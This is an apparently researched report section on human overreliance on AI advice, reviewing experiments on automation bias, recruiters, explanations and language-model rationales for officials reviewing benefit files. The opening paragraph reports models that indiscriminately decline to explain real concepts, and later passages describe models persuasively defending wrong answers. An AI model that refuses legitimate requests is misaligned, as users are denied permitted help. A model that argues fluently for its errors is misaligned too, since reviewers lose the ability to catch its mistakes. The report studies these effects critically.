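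This kind of caution can be indiscriminate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on made-up concepts and found that those that most often declined to explain them also tended to decline more often on real concepts. The models it names are mostly small or old, and Astra's accuracy rose while it guessed less, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

None of these tests measures the error rate for benefit claims or police reports, and an official can't get that rate by averaging their results. She has to check a sample of her own files. Lijo gives a standard formula for how many correct outputs in a row it takes to show that an error rate is below a given level. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 3.125%, and she would need 95 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. She has to start counting again when the supplier replaces the model.

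## Experiments on perceived competence and reliance

The reviewer in the invented office stops checking because she expects few errors. Experimenters can test whether real people do the same by varying either a system's quality or only its reputation, and counting how many of its mistakes participants accept.

### Older automation

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on control-room and cockpit automation long before chatbots existed. They rank systems by how much of a job the machine takes over. At the low end it only filters information for the operator. Further up the scale it interprets the information, then chooses an action, then carries the action out. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how they pooled 18 experiments that compared systems at different points on this scale. (DOA stands for degree of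 automation.)

When the system worked, more automation was associated with better performance and a lighter workload. When it failed, people who had been using more automation performed worse and tended to understand the situation less well. Wickens and his co-authors call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure.

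The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. A language model that recommends refusing a claim does the latter, whereas Horizon only reported a shortfall and left people to decide what to do. But most of the experiments used students, and the −0.34 comes from cases in which the automation stopped and people had to take over manually. People get no such signal from a false figure in a benefits file. The experiments also varied how much the machine did, which is different from how often it was right.

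Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have reduced it. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

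Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- the failure was in a valve of the plant, while the automated assistant itself kept working
- the awareness test asked operators which readings were important but not what the readings currently were
- the operators' own ratings did point to the loss of involvement that the lumberjack effect predicts
- there were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference
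- nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare performance after a failure with

The objection about the valve matters most here. If the assistant never made a mistake, the simulator could not show whether crews would have caught one. Still, Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis included few professionals working in realistic settings, and leave open how far the effect extends to real workplaces.

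Users who never see a system make mistakes have no recent reason to check its output. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an undated working paper, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy directly and built a theoretical model of what should happen. The model supports the paper's title better than the experiment does. Collins's figures for recruiters, in the previous section, match this experiment.

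In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores, with density a·s^(a−1), and weak candidates tend to get low ones, with density a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a is the AI's precision. When a is 1 the scores are random, and as a grows they separate good candidates from weak ones more and more cleanly. If a share p of all candidates are good, the chance P that a candidate with score s is good follows from Bayes' rule:

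P = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can decide from P alone or run a check that costs C and always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1 to her, so she checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C. Unlike the reviewer in the previous section, who treated every file alike, she stops checking the files that look clear but keeps checking the doubtful ones.

Suppose half the candidates are good and a check costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. The model then gives these results:

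| How often the AI alone is right | Files she checks | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

When the AI improves from 75% to 87.5%, her wrong decisions increase by more than half, then fall as it improves further. As in the invented office, this happens without any misplaced trust.

In the top row, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions, which looks absurd. This happens only because the model assumes that checks are perfect. Dell'Acqua accepts that this assumption is unrealistic and says accuracy would still dip if checks were imperfect, though he doesn't prove it.

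Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for the experiment, each with at least a year's experience. He paid their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications for a software post and picked out the candidates with strong maths skills. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested people's maths, so he knew each right answer.

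He randomly gave recruiters an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He also told them how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback. They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

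Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The 75% AI raised this by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% AI by 2.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). A second measure scored each decision from 1 to 10, with higher scores for being confidently right and lower scores for being confidently wrong. The 75% AI added 0.29 to a baseline of 7.08, and the 85% AI added 0.08. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and starting accuracy).

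Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, so he didn't pick the more favorable one after seeing the results. But the claim that recruiters did worse with the better AI rests on the score that includes confidence. If we look only at whether they chose the right people, the safer conclusion is that ten extra points of AI accuracy brought no detectable benefit.

The title also fits the timings less well than it seems to. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application whether they had no AI or the 85% AI. Those with the 75% AI, who were warned that a quarter of its advice was wrong, took roughly 10 seconds longer, although they did not open significantly more sections of the applications. So the weaker AI made recruiters slow down, but the better one did not make them less attentive than they would have been alone.

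The paper does not report overreliance, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Recruiters followed the 85%-accurate AI about 74% of the time and the 75%-accurate AI about 53% of the time. Combined with the recruiters' own accuracy, these rates imply that they accepted about half of the better AI's wrong recommendations and only about 5% of the weaker AI's. Taken at face value, this difference would strongly support the theory.

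The 53% agreement rate is too low to be credible. A recruiter who ignored the 75% AI completely, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would still agree with it about 61% of the time. To agree only 53% of the time and still be right in three cases out of four, recruiters would have needed to be extraordinarily good at spotting this particular AI's mistakes. The 53% more likely measures something other than simple agreement, in which case nobody can calculate overreliance from the published averages.

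Most of the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters, whose share of correct decisions it raised by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. The experienced recruiters may have had more to contribute once they looked carefully, but the groups are small and the recruiters rated their own experience.

The AI gave recommendations without arguing for them, so none of this involved fluent language. The recruiters had also been told its actual accuracy and had tried it on eight applications with feedback. An official with a new chatbot usually has no accuracy figure and has had no such trial.

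### Reputation without a record

Kahn and colleagues' experiment can separate the effect of a system's reliability from the effect of its reputation, which Dell'Acqua's could not do because his better AI really was better. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those 702 were no older than 25 and had been to university, like the cadets.

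Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to its accuracy.

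The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Among comparable members of the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. In the full sample of 9,000, however, how the adviser was described made a difference.

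Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, because a tested system normally deserves more trust. That is a sound rule of thumb, but one sentence about testing nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to change their minds without making the advice any better. A supplier's sales material could have the same effect on an agency.

People's existing opinions of AI may also affect how much they rely on it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. Participants saw guidance that supposedly came from other people or from an AI and was right half the time. Among those with AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those with human guidance, general trust in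 people made no difference. These results are consistent with perceived competence driving reliance, but because the study did not assign attitudes at random, people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect how well they judge faces.

Confidence can also grow through use, even when the output is flawed. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. A version of GPT-4 had written advice for each event, and the researchers had deleted one key step from every answer.

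In a first study, 200 people could choose whether to ask for an AI's advice on planning. Those who asked tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In a second study of 300 people, researchers randomly chose who got the advice, and getting it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in their own planning. People who chose to take or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed important information.

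This resembles the case of the reviewer who can't learn the error rate once she stops checking, except that here confidence rose instead of staying the same. The test was mild, though, because a missing step is harder to notice than a false statement and the participants risked losing only a $10 bonus.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on what people do when a conversational AI gives them a wrong answer. They are mainly interested in systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot, but found so little direct evidence that most of the 18 studies in their table come from related settings. They distinguish three responses that the checking rule treats as one: doubting an answer, checking it (which may or may not reveal the error), and acting on it.

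Almost all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, and few measured doubt. When reliance falls, researchers often infer that people became more sceptical or checked more, although they observed neither. Low reliance could come from careful checking or from blanket distrust, so it is hard to tell from these studies whether capable systems discourage checking.

The review shows that people can doubt an AI system and still rely on it. Spearing and colleagues discredited AI as a source before showing people AI-generated misinformation. General trust in AI fell, but the false claims influenced people's reasoning about as much as before. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students working on diagnoses the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not change how they took the system's advice.

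Bo and colleagues tested three ways to reduce overreliance on a model's advice with 400 people, who solved logic problems from a law-school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures. They added a permanent disclaimer, highlighted words about which the model was uncertain, or had the model imply its answer so that readers had to work it out. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally failed to make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after choosing badly. If an agency made its staff suspicious in this way, they might catch more errors but also ignore more good advice.

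More specific information seems to work better. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. In terms of the checking formula, a reviewer who knows the weak spots can focus on the files where a check is likely to find an error, instead of spreading her effort over every file as she would after a general warning.

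Logs of what people do also show behaviour that a final score doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. People who overrelied often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly. Some hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway, so more reminders to be doubtful would probably not have helped them.

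Some researchers predict that the problem will deepen with use. Kim, Usman and colleagues, whose work the review cites, describe an end state they call *cognitive surrender*, in which people hand their thinking to the AI and also rely on it to monitor that thinking. Blanchard and colleagues present this as a proposal and say it is an open question whether consumers tend to accept answers without checking them. A single laboratory session cannot settle that question, because the prediction is about habits that form over months.

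### When people trust too little

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in a 2015 paper on people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. If people generally react this way, a fluent system that invents a court case might permanently lose an official's trust, even on tasks it does well.

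In his experiment, Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI had been right in more than 99% of cases, and it was in fact always right. Even after seeing feedback on eight applications, they wrongly overruled it about 15% of the time. The more experienced recruiters gained less from this AI than the others. People who have learned to rely on their own judgement may be a good safeguard against a poor system, but they may also worsen the results of an excellent one by overruling it.

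In his model, by contrast, algorithm aversion never leads to worse decisions. Someone who underrates the AI checks more, and since every check reveals the truth, extra checking can only help. Dell'Acqua points out that the model excludes cases where an overconfident person overrules a more accurate system. The recruiters with the perfect AI were in that position.

Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

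Their own experiment suggests that training or selection can reduce overreliance. In the easier trials, where people could check the advice against the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. (The paper also gives figures of 9.0% and 3.9%, but these are shares of all the trials, including those with correct advice.) The cadets were as interested in using AI as the public but more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

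That looks like well-judged trust, but the comparison is rough. The cadets took part three years later than the public, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in untimed practice with feedback. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they cannot tell whether training, motivation or the kind of person who goes to West Point explains it.

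They also report that the cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, although the paper says it was limited to trials in which the AI disagreed. The 702 members of the public had five easy trials each, and about 45% of trials came with AI advice, so there should be roughly 1,580 trials with advice in total, whether or not the AI agreed. The analysis counts 1,592. If trials with agreement were included, people who were right from the start and kept their answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The result for wrong advice is less affected, because following it meant changing an answer.

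People can also underuse a system without distrusting it, because of how the conversation goes. Blanchard and colleagues report that Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models, which included GPT-4o, identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using whatever they normally would. These are older models, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap shows that a very capable system can leave its users uninformed as well as overconfident.

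Blanchard and colleagues doubt that telling people an answer comes from an AI makes everyone more careful, partly because the organisation that prints the disclaimer often also advertises the system as reliable. The same label could make one person wary and suggest quality to another, depending on what they have heard.

### The missing comparisons

To test whether fluency itself leads to undeserved trust, a researcher would have to vary how polished an answer is while keeping its accuracy the same. Apart from experiments on explanations, the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table that come closest varied how certain or polite the AI sounded. Pak and colleagues mixed invented answers with correct ones in a hard quiz and varied the chatbot's politeness. According to their title, politeness made people less susceptible to the false answers, so pleasant language does not necessarily make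 people less careful. But certainty and politeness are only parts of fluency, and even a rude answer can be well written.

Colombatto and colleagues came close to a direct test. They randomly gave people the same kind of advice as either bullet points or full prose, but treated the comparison as exploratory and did not report the result.

Blanchard and colleagues cite one experiment as direct evidence that fluency persuades. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate political topics, and GPT-4 changed more minds than human opponents did when it had personal information about the person it was debating. However, the researchers introduced no errors, and they measured shifts in opinion on questions without a correct answer. GPT-4's advantage may also have come from tailoring its arguments to the person rather than from smoother prose. The experiment shows that a language model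 can persuade people, but it does not show that officials will miss its mistakes because it writes well.

Comparisons with simple software are even rarer. The closest in the review is an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, in which people chose a car using either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. The language model sometimes got product details wrong, and people found it more satisfying to use even when their decisions were less accurate. The experiment is useful because it compares a fluent system with older software on the same task. But a search engine returns a list of pages, so its users have to compare sources, whereas Horizon produced a single figure that its users couldn't compare with anything.

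Blanchard and colleagues say that to show AI advisers make people less careful, researchers would have to compare them with conventional search, sources that do not involve AI, or whatever people ordinarily use, and that researchers have not yet produced this evidence. They are mainly concerned with consumers. For public bodies, the natural baseline is the rule-based program that the language model would replace.

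An experiment on that question could give caseworkers the same overpayment figures, some of them false, either as plain output from benefits software or in a paragraph from a language model. Both groups would get the same stated accuracy and the same access to the file. The researchers would record separately who doubted a figure, who opened the file, who found the error and who sent the demand for repayment. A third group could get the paragraph in clumsy prose, to separate the effect of polish from the effect of having any text. If the groups differed only in how often they opened the file, fluency would be changing the decision to check. If they opened it equally often but those who read the polished paragraph missed more errors, fluency would be making the checks less effective.

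## Experiments on explanations

Horizon showed a postmaster a shortfall but gave no reason for it. A language model can supply a reason for almost any figure, right or wrong. The reason could help people catch mistakes by giving them one more thing to check, but it could also persuade them that they don't need to check. Experimenters have tested this by giving people AI advice with and without an explanation and recording what they do when the advice is wrong.

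### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Early experiments seemed to favour explanations, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. Anything that made people agree with it more would therefore raise their scores, including blind trust. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

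Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Some of their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

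For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers found no software that could write a reasonable explanation, so they condensed arguments from a preparation book to at most two sentences each. The book defended only the correct answers, so when the AI was wrong, the researchers wrote an argument for its answer that matched the others in tone and length. A language model now writes such arguments automatically when it defends a mistake.

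Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score made people more accurate on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they got 89% right with this help and 82% without it. Adding explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy further on any task. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

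These effects can easily cancel out. Suppose the AI is right in 84 cases out of 100, and an explanation leads people to get one more of those 84 right and one more of the other 16 wrong. Total accuracy stays the same, but one more of the AI's errors gets through. That could be worse overall in a public office, because a program can repeat its mistake in every similar file, while individual caseworkers' mistakes are more scattered.

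On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task without help and learned to rely on it less. They write in their abstract that explanations increased acceptance regardless of whether the AI was right, but this was true of only two of the three tasks.

The researchers also had the AI explain both its first and second choices when its confidence was low. As they had hoped, people then agreed with it less often on those questions. But people's accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer helps only those who can then find the right one.

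### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Nobody has run the experiment with benefits software described in the previous section, but a field experiment at MIT Solve comes fairly close. MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 real proposals for a competition on health equity. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 people from a wider community of volunteers and other screeners. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal was good enough to go on to the next stage.

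The evaluators made some decisions without AI, some with only a recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some with a recommendation plus a written rationale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, wrote both the recommendations and the rationales, so any difference between the two AI conditions should come from the rationale.

Evaluators who did not see GPT-4's advice made the same decision as it did in 54% of cases. With the advice, agreement rose to roughly 75%, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the latest version of the paper. Agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, so most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. These rates include agreement with both good and bad advice, so they do not measure overreliance.

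The rationales had the most effect when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Evaluators who read one were especially likely to follow that advice. The researchers then compared the evaluators' decisions with those of a panel of four experts. Recommendations without rationales brought the evaluators closer to the panel, a result that *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) also reports from the latest version of the study. Recommendations with rationales did not bring them closer. Evaluators who read the rationales passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but they rejected substantially more that it would have passed.

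The researchers call it a *productive override* when an evaluator recognises bad advice and rejects it. The rationales made this less common. In a passage that Wright quotes, the paper attributes the change to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

The result changed between versions. In the 2025 conference abstract, both AI groups did better than evaluators working alone, and the rationales added no further benefit. In the latest version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The more reliable finding is the one common to both versions, that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions. Decisions were counted as better if they were closer to those of four experts, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have worked.

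An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, suggests that the extra compliance came from recommendations based on subjective criteria. Some of the competition's criteria were objective, such as whether the application contained certain facts, and others were matters of judgement. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, its rationale made no difference to whether people followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had read a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

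The draft also used records of mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the advice came with a rationale. So some people did use the rationales to find fault with the advice. But the clicks don't show whether evaluators disagreed because they looked closely or looked closely because they already disagreed.

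This effect is worrying in rejections because a wrongly rejected proposal may never be looked at again, whereas someone at the next stage can still stop one that was wrongly passed. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for such explanations in fraud detection and compliance screening, where more conservative decisions may be desirable. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a reason for caution here, since a well-written case against each family would hardly have made officials less ready to presume fraud.

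### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people who accept an AI's answer without checking its explanation are often making a sensible choice. On their account, people weigh the effort and reward of working on a problem against those of accepting the answer. Someone who works on it can either solve it alone or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. An explanation changes this choice if it makes checking much easier than solving, but not if it is as hard to follow as the problem itself.

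In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos gave the example of an earlier reading comprehension experiment, in which people could check the AI's answer either by doing the exercise themselves or by working through the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so she was not surprised that people just accepted the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested an idea close to the reviewer's checking rule in the invented office, in five studies with 731 participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion about which one was right. The AI was right exactly 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. In the explanation condition, a highlighted line showed the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

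The first study compared mazes of three sizes, the largest a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes were harder. Explanations that showed the route made no notable difference in the small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the large ones. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too. The result is still compatible with their account, which doesn't say exactly how difficult a task must be before an explanation starts to help.

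The second and third studies varied how hard the explanation was to use. One version replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace through the maze step by step. Overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to follow. In the fourth study, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand and the mazes were hard.

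So people do use explanations to catch errors when checking is worth the effort. But in these experiments, whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation showed the mistake, and anyone who followed the line would reach the wall. A language model's rationale often doesn't show its mistakes. Its account of why a claimant is ineligible may leave out the one document that proves it wrong, and a reader can't discover that omission by reading the account more carefully.

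Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They gave the AI no name or personality, called its answers "suggestions", and did not tell people how accurate it was. This was a good way to isolate the effect of effort, but it means the maze tasks can't show whether people would check as carefully if the explanation came from a system that wrote like an expert.

### Experiments with language models

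Cohen, Kraus and two colleagues tested model-written explanations on two very different tasks. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes the work in detail. In one experiment, 27 people attempted visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then slipped to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

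Two further experiments, one using the visual puzzles and one using LSAT questions, gave each group a different kind of help. The table compares people who read a language model's explanation with people who saw only the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The LSAT figures in the middle column are calculated from each group's overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy of 60%.

| Task and type of help | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
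|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, explanation | about 89% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, probability | 55% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found. On the LSAT questions, people who read explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they were telling good advice from bad, as explanations are supposed to help people do. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 48.5% for people who saw only its answer.

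These results all come from groups of about 20 people. For the LSAT questions, 47.5% and 35.0% would be 38 and 28 correct answers out of 80. The differences in how often people caught errors on the puzzles fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*, but in August 2026 they gave it a more cautious title about different strategies for different tasks.

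SmarterArticles suggests that the explanations helped on the LSAT because they were in the same medium as the problem. If an explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can check this against the passage. But the reader has to turn a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes first, much like the written directions in the maze study. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole answer, because the LSAT explanations in Bansal's study were also short arguments about a written passage, and they made people worse at catching errors.

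The difference may come from how well the wrong answers were argued. Bansal and colleagues wrote their arguments for wrong answers by hand to sound as good as the correct ones, whereas a language model defending a wrong answer may leave a false step that an attentive reader can find. If so, better models could remove this advantage by defending their mistakes more convincingly. The participants differed too. Cohen and colleagues recruited mostly people with a background in science or engineering, through university mailing lists, while Bansal and colleagues used crowd workers. The groups were also small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

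*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a larger experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. Narrative explanations somewhat increased how often people relied on the AI's predictions, but did not substantially change the accuracy of people's decisions at any level of persuasiveness. There were early signs that the most persuasive explanations did some harm. This result is milder than the MIT Solve one, where the rationales cancelled out the benefit of the advice.

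Other features of an answer may matter more than whether it contains an argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

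Sources are useful because a reader can open them, if they exist. Contradictions also warn the reader that something is wrong, but they are a flaw that developers are trying to remove. If a model stopped contradicting itself but still made mistakes, those mistakes would be harder to catch.

Long explanations can mislead people in the same way as polished ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people generally overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

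A statement of low confidence in a particular answer can show a reader where to check, if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, like the one that made no difference to the medical students, can't help a reader choose which answers to check because it applies equally to all of them.

### Reasons that a reader can check

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make an error easier to find, and mislead when they only make the answer sound complete. The line through the maze wall is the clearest case of a checkable explanation. GPT-4's opinions about how promising a health project was are close to the other extreme, because an evaluator had no quick way to show that those opinions were wrong.

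In the formula for uncaught errors, a checkable explanation reduces the effort of a check or raises the chance that the check succeeds. A merely persuasive explanation does neither, and leads the reader to underestimate the error rate or to think that reading the explanation was itself a check.

An explanation that some readers can check may persuade others who can't. Suppose a model refuses a housing claim and explains that the applicant's savings of £17,200 exceed the limit of £16,000. A caseworker with the bank statements can check the savings figure in a minute. A supervisor who sees only the model's summary can confirm that 17,200 is more than 16,000, but can't tell whether the model counted the same account twice.

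An explanation can also be easy to check without showing whether the AI's answer is correct. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI used biographies to predict whether people were teachers or professors, and showed which words it had relied on. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", instead of the person's work. They suspected bias, but knowing that the AI had used a bad reason did not tell them whether the person was a teacher or a professor, and their corrections were no more accurate than when the highlighted words were relevant to the job.

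### Officials with a caseload

An official differs from a participant in a maze study mainly in how much time she has and what she loses by being wrong. Suppose she has 40 files to decide in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about 11 minutes for each. If working out a claim from scratch takes half an hour and comparing the model's rationale with the whole file takes 25 minutes, she can do neither. If the rationale links every figure to its payslip and she can check those in four minutes, she has time to do so for every file. On Vasconcelos's account, explanations should therefore be most valuable in offices like this, where the work is hard and staff have little time for it.

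But a shortage of time also makes it more tempting to accept a polished rationale. A working-paper version of the MIT Solve study by Lane and Boussioux reports the oversight paradox under high cognitive load, which many caseworkers face all day. The effect of money in the fourth maze study also suggests that caseworkers will be tempted to accept such rationales, since they usually earn nothing extra for finding an error.

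Some people prefer not to see an AI's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI was penalising women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even at the cost of profit. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An agency with a savings target could give its staff a similar motive, and they would then not read even a perfectly checkable explanation.

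Professional knowledge protects people less than one might hope. The experts at MIT Solve were swayed about as much as the other evaluators. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary-care doctors and laypeople in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, looked at experts whose work had no single right answer. The researchers gave 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, a dataset and an AI agent to help them analyse it and recommend a policy. Four points in the analysis and the final recommendation each had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

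The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). Since both options were reasonable, none of this was overreliance in the strict sense. Every participant also heard the agent's arguments, so we can't tell from this study how much they would have deferred to a recommendation without them.

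The specialists' written explanations afterwards are more troubling for a public office. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Where the law requires a person to review a decision, the written reasons on file are often the only sign that someone did. A caseworker could give good reasons in her own name and sincerely believe them, even if she had taken both the reasons and the decision from the machine.

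## Fabricated citations in court filings and rulings

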